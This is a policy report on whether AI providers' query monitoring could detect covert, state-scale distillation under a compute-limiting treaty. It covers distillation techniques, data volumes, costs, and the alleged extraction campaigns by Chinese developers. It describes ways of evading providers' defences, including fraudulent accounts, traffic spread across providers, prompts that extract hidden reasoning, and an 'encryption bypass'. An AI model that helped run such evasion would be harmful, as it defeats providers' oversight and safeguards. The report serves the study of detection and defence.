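# Detecting state-scale distillation through query monitoring at AI model providers

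## Distillation, training limits and the case for watching queries

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer can distil its own large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, or it can use a teacher that belongs to someone else. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends queries and receives answers. A customer who keeps the answers can train a new model on them. The technique itself is uncontroversial. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of covert distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), but even they describe the technique as legitimate and useful in research.

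Distillation would pose a particular problem for a treaty that limits AI training. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several, and most would limit the computation that a state may spend on training a model. A state under that limit could still gain capability by querying models that foreign companies run. Because these providers handle every query, they could use query monitoring, which means checking the content, volume and timing of queries for signs of such an effort. Whether this could help verify a treaty depends first on how distillation works and on what the treaty's other checks would miss.

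### How distillation through an API works

In the simplest version, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, and trains the student on the pairs. Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this on a small scale in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). They sampled 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sent them to OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and stored the responses. They then trained freely available models of 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on this data, passing through it three times. At each point in a stored answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the teacher's token more likely. Training runs entirely on the developer's own chips, so once the answers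 are stored, the developer can train on them as often as it likes without sending the provider another query.

*SODA* (2026) describes plain imitation of this kind as the standard method for distilling proprietary models. A known weakness is that the student practises only on text that the teacher wrote. When the student later makes a mistake, it has to continue from a point that no training example covered, and the errors can compound over a long answer. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) adds that a student can copy a teacher's style closely and still lack the competence behind it. The Microsoft experiment is consistent with these limits. Imitation raised the 14-billion-parameter student from 50.0 to 50.6 on a chat test where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, and the student's score fell on a different set of instructions. The student started so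 close to the teacher that the test left little room for improvement, so the small gain is better evidence of the method's limits outside its training data than of what distillation can do at best.

Developers therefore ask teacher models for their working as well as their final answers. A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer, gives the student every intermediate step to learn from. Providers guard these traces because they are valuable. Anthropic, for example, has its Claude models summarise their internal reasoning so that copied transcripts are less useful for training.

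A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and training then reinforces the ones that scored well. This directly addresses the weakness of imitation, since the feedback concerns the student's own mistakes. The teacher can also create practice tasks, model solutions, and automatic tests that check whether an attempt succeeded. The student then learns largely from its own successful attempts, and the training data can contain very little of the teacher's prose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Chinese developers used Claude in all of these ways, and also to filter training data and clean up reasoning traces they had already collected.

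These uses would look different to a provider. Imitation requires collecting a great many answers, often long ones. Grading produces queries that contain another model's attempts, and these continue for as long as the student is training. Writing a set of practice tasks may take relatively few queries, but the tasks can then support thousands of practice runs that the provider never handles. Providers usually measure distillation by the number of exchanges, each consisting of a query and its answer, which will track imitation much better than task writing.

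### What text from an API leaves out

In its original form, distillation used more than text. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one, and a developer who owns the teacher can train the student to match the whole set. At each position the student minimises

−Σ q(a) log p(a),

where q(a) is the probability that the teacher gives to token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives 0.6 to one token, 0.3 to a second and 0.1 to a third. The owner learns from a single query that the second token was a reasonable alternative and the third a poor one. An API customer typically receives only the token that the teacher picked. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, q then becomes 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, the sum shrinks to −log p(y) for the chosen token y, and distillation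 turns into ordinary training on example text.

Matching probabilities also requires the two models to split text into the same tokens, but the strongest commercial teachers usually offer neither the probabilities nor a shared set of tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that text mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and tone, so a small student spends part of its training learning to sound like the teacher.

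*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how much a student model loses by learning from a teacher's text instead of its probabilities. The teacher was an open model, so it could supply either. The student, with 4 billion parameters, was tested on four sets of competition mathematics problems. It averaged 15.6 per cent before training, and the teacher averaged 56.5. Training the student to imitate the teacher's text raised its average to 17.3 per cent, while training it on the probabilities raised it to 32.8. A third method, also limited to text, reached 45.9. This method compares the teacher's answers with the student's, derives a list of grading criteria for each problem, and rewards the student for meeting them.

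This result covers one pair of models in one subject, and the best-performing method is the paper's own. It still shows that serious distillation is possible when a provider withholds probabilities. Text carries less information per exchange than probabilities do, but how much a student model gains from it depends heavily on the training method.

### What a training treaty would check, and what it could miss

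Treaty drafts focus on computation because it is easier to observe than data or ideas. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of manufacturers. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. One example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Existing models could stay in service. To enforce these limits, the parties would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common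 AI chip, outside a monitored facility.

Other proposals rely on similar tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight of them, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, chip registries, satellite surveillance, power monitoring and whistleblower protection. None of the measures involves inspecting the queries that customers send to AI models. That is hardly surprising, since the review covers only agreements based on controlling hardware, but it does show a gap in these proposals.

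An inspector in a state that distils can measure only the student's training, which may stay under the cap. The computation that made the teacher capable took place abroad, perhaps years earlier and perhaps lawfully, and only text crosses the border. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and related ways of reusing models can cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten. Scher and colleagues put the training computation for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the threshold for the proposed ban. A tenfold saving would bring an equivalent model down to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft would permit under supervision.

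The tenfold figure is an upper estimate. It is based largely on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments behind such estimates were run for other purposes. One comparison they cite, which used the teacher's probabilities, found a saving of 60 per cent, a 2.5-fold reduction.

Training an existing model on a teacher's answers takes far less computation than building a new one. Even if every conversation in the Microsoft experiment had run to its maximum length, plain imitation by the largest student would have needed only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a fiftieth of the draft treaty's lowest monitoring threshold. The estimate excludes the student's original training, which for an existing model would predate the treaty. The experiment was far too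 modest to change any state's position, and a serious programme would use much more computation, but it could use many times more and still stay below the threshold.

Distillation reduces the computation needed to violate a treaty limiting training, and smaller training runs are also easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first part of a treaty to fail as violations require less computation.

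Hardware checks could close some of this gap. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would confirm that runs in the monitored range use only approved methods, and the parties could leave distillation from foreign models off the approved list. Future chips might also keep better records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the computation and the data that went into it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends the record to data brought in from outside, since a developer could otherwise "launder" computation by importing the product of an earlier run. The record would be a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash can later prove which file a developer used, but not whether a person or a foreign model wrote the contents. An auditor would have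 to examine the data and trace their origin to establish that. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places these chips among the mechanisms that still require research and development.

The legal remedies face the same difficulty, because they work only if someone can establish that distillation took place. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators treat a student model as covered whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Ansari concludes that checks on training computation will eventually need support from tests of what models can do. Such tests could show that a state's model is suspiciously strong for its declared training, but a better algorithm might explain that equally well.

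### The argument for provider monitoring

Providers hold records of the one step in distillation that chip inspectors cannot observe, the collection of the teacher's answers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a frontier model as "expensive to train and cheap to query". The low price of queries makes distillation attractive to a state under a training cap, and the queries have to pass through a company's systems. For query monitoring to become a working layer of the treaty, six things have to be true.

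1. Distillation large enough to raise a state's strongest models needs many queries. If a few thousand well-chosen answers were enough, the effort would disappear into a provider's daily traffic.
2. The queries leave traces that the provider can record and connect. The US agencies allege that campaigns, meaning coordinated efforts to collect outputs through many accounts, spread their requests over several companies, in which case each company would hold only a fragment.
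3. The traces differ from those of ordinary use. Students with the same homework send similar questions, and so do a company's automated scripts. For this reason among others, Khilar regards monitoring as a filter and not a wall.
4. Someone can tie the campaign to a state. The account holder may be a reseller, the reseller's client a private company, and the company may be acting purely for its own profit.
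5. Monitoring covers the teachers that matter. A state that is shut out of one model can turn to another of similar strength, including open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run without a provider.
6. The findings can reach the treaty's parties, and the parties have reason to believe them. The evidence would come from private companies, some of them competitors of the firms they accuse, and it would contain customers' data.

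A company that wants to protect its own product needs only the first three points, because it can close suspicious accounts without knowing who is behind them. A treaty needs all six, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another. A monitor that catches nearly every campaign at three American companies does little to prevent distillation if anyone can download an equally capable teacher model. Even perfect coverage would not resolve a dispute if the other parties dismissed every report as commercial rivalry.

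If each of the six premises held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 53 per cent of cases. If five held that often and the sixth in only one case out of ten, the figure would drop to about 6 per cent. The real premises are not independent, and most are matters of degree. A campaign that needs more queries, for instance, will usually leave more traces. But the weakest premise still limits what the whole arrangement can achieve, however good the rest become.

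## How much teacher output distillation needs

Query monitoring can only work if distillers have to send enough queries for a provider to notice. Researchers have published many of the datasets they used for distillation, which range from fewer than a thousand teacher answers to several million. The student model's abilities before distillation explain much of this difference.

### Published training recipes

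*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one of the smallest datasets to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dataset had 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The student's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, compared with the teacher's 60.0 per cent.

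The project took far more than 1,000 queries. The researchers collected Gemini's answers to 59,029 questions, then discarded most of them to leave a hard, varied and well-formatted set. To find the hard questions, they tested two Qwen models on them and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the answers, which probably took another 100,000 queries or so. Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 53.3 per cent, only one problem better than training on the chosen thousand, while a thousand picked at random from the filtered pool gave 36.7 per cent.

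Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *LIMO* with 817 examples. They selected these from tens of millions of problems using open-weight models, so no provider could see the filtering. The solutions came from human experts and several open models. Muennighoff's team also switched to an open teacher later, replacing the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

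DeepSeek's own distilled models used much more data. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company trained students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples from R1, of which 600,000 involved reasoning and 200,000 covered writing and other general tasks. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so the samples never passed through a foreign API, but they show how much data a serious developer chose to use. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used up to 1.2 million examples to train a student of only 7 billion parameters.

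| Recipe | Teacher | Student | Examples | AIME 2024 score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Several open models and human experts | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 817 | 16.5 before, 57.1 after |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1,000, chosen from 59,000 | 26.7 before, 50.0 after |
| DeepSeek's distilled models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 800,000 | 72.6 after |
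| Guha and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.2 million | 15.0 before, 69.0 after |

Scores are safest to compare within a row, since the same Qwen model started at 16.5 in one study and 26.7 in another. More data does not always produce a better student. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, a model of similar size, was trained with 3.9 million examples and reinforcement learning, but averaged 53.2 per cent on the 12 tests where Guha and colleagues' student averaged 55.3 per cent.

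Finding a good recipe for a distillation dataset can take more teacher output than the finished dataset contains. Guha and colleagues compared 62 sources of questions and collected 31,600 answers from DeepSeek-R1 for each, or nearly 2 million answers before settling on a design. They published their findings, so a later developer can skip most of that work. They also found that asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times was an effective way to enlarge the dataset, but this repetition would leave a pattern visible to the provider.

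These recipes cover small and medium-sized students, and frontier model developers do not publish their complete recipes. Open research in late 2026 still includes work at this scale. For example, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains on 536,258 conversations containing 906 million tokens of model output, or about 1,690 tokens per conversation.

### Bringing out a skill or adding one

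A thousand examples probably help so much because the student could already solve many of the problems, and the examples taught it to use the skills it had. Researchers call this elicitation. In extraction, the student lacks the skill and has to learn it from the teacher's answers, so the gains keep growing with the amount of data.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* is an early account of this difference. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving did not improve, even with more data. Narrow imitation worked much better. A model trained on about 6,000 examples in the style of one factual quiz came close to ChatGPT's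 accuracy on that quiz.

The team concluded that a weak model could match ChatGPT across all tasks only with a dataset approaching the size of those used for pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. The team advised developers to build better base models instead. The researchers gathered their broad dataset from conversations that other people had posted online and sent no queries for it, so a provider monitoring queries would have had none of theirs to detect.

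Later developers did have better base models, and their results fit the same explanation. Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models of the same size and architecture on the same 817 examples. The newer model, whose pretraining included more and better mathematics, scored 57.1 per cent on AIME 2024, while the older one scored 10.0. In another case, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 63.3 per cent after training on about 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, but a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the same data scored 14.3, no better than before.

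Khilar measured both regimes on school mathematics problems. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters gained 9.8 points from 100 examples and nothing further from 900. A smaller model, SmolLM2, started at 3.5 per cent and gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000, so ten times as much data roughly doubled its gain. These are tiny models, and the answers came from existing datasets instead of a live teacher, so the shape of the curves is more informative than the numbers.

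The boundary is unclear in practice. DeepSeek's student was the same size as Muennighoff and colleagues' but was trained on 800 times as many examples and scored 22.6 points higher. DeepSeek also used a stronger teacher, so volume may not explain the whole difference. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a student trained on 1,000 examples could ever match DeepSeek's score.

A state whose model already contains a skill may not need a foreign teacher to bring it out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a base model by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent without any worked solutions to imitate. This took 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. By comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues' training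 run on a teacher's outputs used seven H100-hours. When the model already contains the skill, a small distillation effort mostly saves computation, which is still an advantage for a state under a treaty's compute cap.

### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers add parameters or data. For ordinary training, a common form is

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

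where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Because D sits in the denominator, each doubling of the data helps less than the one before.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar law for students that learn from a teacher, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. The student's error depended on its own size, the number of tokens it learned from, and the teacher's error. The teacher's size and length of training mattered only through their effect on the teacher's error.

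With unlimited data or compute, distillation did no better than ordinary training. It was more efficient only when the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and when the teacher already existed or had other uses. A state that is under a compute cap but can query foreign models would probably meet both conditions. A treaty that caps training compute would therefore push states towards the conditions where distillation helps most.

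In these experiments, strengthening the teacher past a certain point made it harder for the student to imitate and produced a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. Guha and colleagues found similarly, with text alone, that QwQ-32B taught their student better than DeepSeek-R1 did, although R1 scored higher on the same tests. A distiller therefore has reason to query models below the frontier, and a monitor that covers only the strongest model would miss those queries.

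The law is limited here because Busbridge and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full probabilities. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) treats a set of teacher answers as an approximation of the probabilities that produced them, which suggests that a student trained on text would need more tokens to learn the same amount.

Broad extraction might require far more teacher output than the thousand-example recipes. A common rule for ordinary pretraining is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a student with 70 billion parameters trained only on teacher output would need roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, or 280 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each. A state would rarely need that much, because it could pretrain on ordinary text and use the teacher only for what that text lacks.

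### When the teacher grades the student's own answers

Having the teacher grade the student's own answers, known as on-policy distillation, has become a standard part of training after the pretraining stage, according to *DIAL-OPD* (2026). In the version that *Miles v0.1* (2026) sets out, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student wrote. The training signal for a token y is

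log q(y) − log p(y),

where q(y) is the teacher's probability and p(y) the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher 0.8, the signal is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the token more likely. If the student favoured the token more than the teacher did, the signal is negative. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most earlier work compares only the token the student chose, though other versions compare several of its likeliest options.

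*1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) matches or beats full training while training the student on only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the tokens. This would not reduce queries in proportion, because the teacher still has to process the text leading up to each chosen token.

An API customer who cannot see the probabilities would have to ask for a score or a written assessment instead. If a foreign teacher model had scored every attempt in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run, it would have handled about 5.3 million exchanges. Most of the replies could have been only a few tokens long, so counting output tokens would badly understate how much the teacher was used.

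Developers can reduce how much grading they need from a teacher model in two ways. A program can check mathematics and code, and DeepSeek used no teacher to grade them. For open-ended work, developers can train a separate model on the teacher's judgements and use it to score later attempts. DeepSeek had its own V3 model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and trained the scoring model on the 66,000 pairs it kept. A foreign teacher in V3's place would have received at least 264,000 queries, all before the main training run.

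Using a teacher to write tasks requires even less output. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning. If a teacher wrote one problem per exchange, 80,000 exchanges could support millions of practice attempts on the developer's own chips.

### What the output would cost

Suppose a distiller collects one million exchanges, each with 5,000 tokens of output, from a model that costs $25 per million output tokens. It receives 5 billion tokens and pays $125,000. The largest campaign that Anthropic alleges involved 151 million exchanges. At the same length and price, those would total 755 billion tokens and cost about $19 million.

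The length is assumed, because Anthropic does not give the length of the exchanges it counted, and $25 is an illustrative price for a frontier model. If the exchanges were as short as the conversations in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, the larger campaign would come to about 255 billion tokens and $6.4 million. The estimate leaves out the text a customer sends, which could make up most of the cost when a teacher grades long answers or works through a large codebase.

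Even the higher figure is small for a state. 755 billion tokens would be about 5,000 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used in their 2023 experiments, and enough to pretrain a model of 38 billion parameters from scratch by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Gudibande and colleagues thought that broad imitation would take an "unwieldy" amount of data. If Anthropic's count is right and the exchanges were anything like this long, a large company can now collect that much in three months. But many of the exchanges may have been repetitive or unsuitable for training, so the useful amount could be much smaller.

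### How much distillation explains about Chinese models

The American agencies and the Chinese developers they accuse give very different accounts of what distillation has contributed. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also say the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training its V3 model is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

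The agencies infer the importance of distillation mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because the amount of data a company collects is a poor measure of how much its models gained. The cost argument also needs care, because a billion tokens cost only $25,000 at $25 per million. Buying the "billions of tokens" that the agencies mention would therefore add little to the $5.6 million. The larger saving would be the research and computation that DeepSeek would otherwise have needed to produce equally good data.

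Timing is also a problem. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but several, including GPT-5, came out after R1's first release in January 2025 and can only have contributed to later versions.

DeepSeek's own account supports the case for local engineering. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reinforcement learning run that needed no reasoning traces from a teacher, and the company published the method in detail. The base model is harder to assess. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It says that it did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining, and that all the data in that phase occurred naturally on the web. This statement covers only that phase, not the later stages of training.

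Independent experiments give the engineering case some indirect support. Ye and colleagues' results with two Qwen models and Gudibande and colleagues' results with larger students both suggest that a student's base model limits what it can gain from a modest amount of teacher output. A company that had not built a strong base model would get little from a million reasoning traces.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, accepts that benchmarks cannot settle the matter. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) recognises genuine engineering gains in China alongside the alleged distillation. It compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The agencies trace the campaigns back to at least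 late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the activity they describe, and the gap grew again while that activity was allegedly under way. However, earlier distillation may have gone unreported, and the figures are approximate readings from a chart. In a later comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was only 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, the model the agencies say Moonshot distilled to train K3.

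The two explanations are compatible. Strong local engineering helps a model learn more from a teacher, and the teacher's output then saves some of the remaining work. Separating their contributions would require training the same base model with and without the teacher's output, which only the developers can do. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development remains plausible for some models but unproven for the sector as a whole.

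### Which goals need volumes that a provider could notice

There is no fixed number of exchanges at which a campaign becomes detectable. According to SCSP, Anthropic has publicly attributed a campaign of about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Providers can evidently detect some campaigns of that size, but nobody knows how many similar ones they have missed.

Distillation can achieve several useful goals with relatively little teacher output. Bringing out mathematical reasoning in a strong base model took about a thousand examples, and a careful distiller could choose its questions before querying the teacher. Copying a narrow skill took about 6,000 examples. Building a library of practice problems might take tens of thousands of exchanges. Monitoring query volume alone would be a poor way to detect any of these efforts, particularly if the queries were spread over months and several providers.

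Broad reasoning ability is a borderline case. Published recipes use between half a million and a few million examples, more than some campaigns that providers say they have caught, but a million exchanges spread over a year come to fewer than 3,000 a day. Having the teacher regularly grade a student model's attempts also takes millions of exchanges, unless the developer trains its own grader.

Monitoring has the best chance of detecting broad extraction. If a state's models lack knowledge or skills that the teacher acquired through much more training, the evidence suggests that distilling them takes at least billions of tokens, and perhaps hundreds of billions. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, that is between about a million exchanges and tens of millions or more. Anthropic says it found in its own research that fewer exchanges than the alleged campaigns collected can produce significant gains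 in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It hasn't published figures from that research, so the number of exchanges needed could be well below the volumes it has reported for the campaigns.

How much teacher output a state needs therefore depends on how far its models lag behind the leading foreign ones. None of the published recipes improves a frontier model, and a state's strongest models would be at the frontier. A state close to the foreign leaders may already have most of the underlying ability, and could then gain from so few answers that a provider would struggle to notice. If a treaty cap holds its models back while foreign models keep improving, the state will have to extract more of the ability it wants, and the number of queries should rise with the gap.

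## The accusations against Chinese developers since 2025

Since January 2025, American AI companies and government agencies have publicly accused at least eight Chinese developers of covertly distilling American models. These accusations are the best available record of query monitoring in practice, because most of them rest on what providers found in their own logs. The early claims concerned one company and included no figures. By September 2026, the accusers were publishing request and account counts and lists of targeted models.

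### The first claims about DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

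In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. The finding gave the claim official backing but little independent support, because the committee drew on information from OpenAI.

### The disclosures of February 2026

A year later, in a memo of 12 February 2026, OpenAI complained to the same committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and used "obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports. OpenAI also extended the complaint to other Chinese model providers and to university laboratories. At about the same time, Google warned of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, but did not name a company behind it.

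On 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed only 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, which had drawn nearly all the earlier suspicion. DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a list of criteria, and produce harmless versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these harmless versions to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

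Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million exchanges, mostly on coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use. MiniMax had the largest share, with 13 million exchanges on coding and tool use. Anthropic says it found the MiniMax campaign in progress. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model, but Anthropic says the timing of the campaign also matched MiniMax's public product plans.

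Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate in April, cited the documents from all three American companies and described providers' efforts to detect and prevent model misuse in general as having "mixed success".

### The White House memorandum and the Alibaba letter

The White House took up the issue in April 2026 with a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the White House was accusing China, whereas the companies had accused particular developers. This turned a dispute over terms of service into one between governments, although the official evidence was still limited. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) says that the US government's accusations before September contained less detail than its later advisory.

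Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had collected 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June. This was 1.7 times the combined total alleged against the three companies in the February disclosure. Anthropic argued that distillation could speed China's progress towards the capabilities of Mythos Preview, an advanced Claude model that it had not released to the public.

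By late July, pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic had led Trump administration officials to threaten sanctions on Chinese companies, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

### The two reports of September 2026

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The most important part for a treaty is the statement that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies do not make the stronger claim that Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns.

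Much of the advisory lists American models alongside the Chinese models they allegedly helped to train. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model, and tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into acting as if it were a MiniMax product. The agencies also say that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to develop the coding skills of its Step 4, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The advisory gives a total of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is too vague to indicate the number of campaigns.

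The lists also mix different kinds of conduct. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have used without an account.

Anthropic published its own report on 10 September, covering campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Five of them are also in the agencies' advisory. The other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime, and Anthropic's report omits StepFun, which the advisory names. The overlap is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would provide, because Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities, and the agencies may have relied on that intelligence for their account of Claude.

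Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured, at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train three generations of Qwen models. It also used Claude for its own research, including model designs and reinforcement learning environments.

The report accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot allegedly presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

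According to Anthropic, the forwarded requests included live passwords for a Russian government database and camera footage from a user who probably belonged to the Chinese military. If this is right, the people responsible for that footage did not know it was going to an American company. That would be evidence against close state control of the relay, though officials could still have known about distillation in general.

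Zhipu allegedly used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured, to grade other models' answers and to write practice tasks. It also ran a campaign aimed at hacking skills, in which it wrote security puzzles, collected solutions from another American company's leading model and used Claude to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried its Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results.

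Xiaomi allegedly replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude to produce training data. Most of this traffic arrived just as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that the company offered the trial to gather material. The report also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller of American models through a shell company. It gives no counts for either company.

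Anthropic's September report does not confirm the agencies' claim that month about Moonshot and Kimi K3. Anthropic acknowledges only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic chose not to publish.

### Accusations since September

OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and describes an effort to extract the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The activity grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

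OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to add any, citing security. The campaign was small compared with those Anthropic describes, so its detection suggests that a provider can notice a coordinated effort at this scale if the prompts share an unusual technique.

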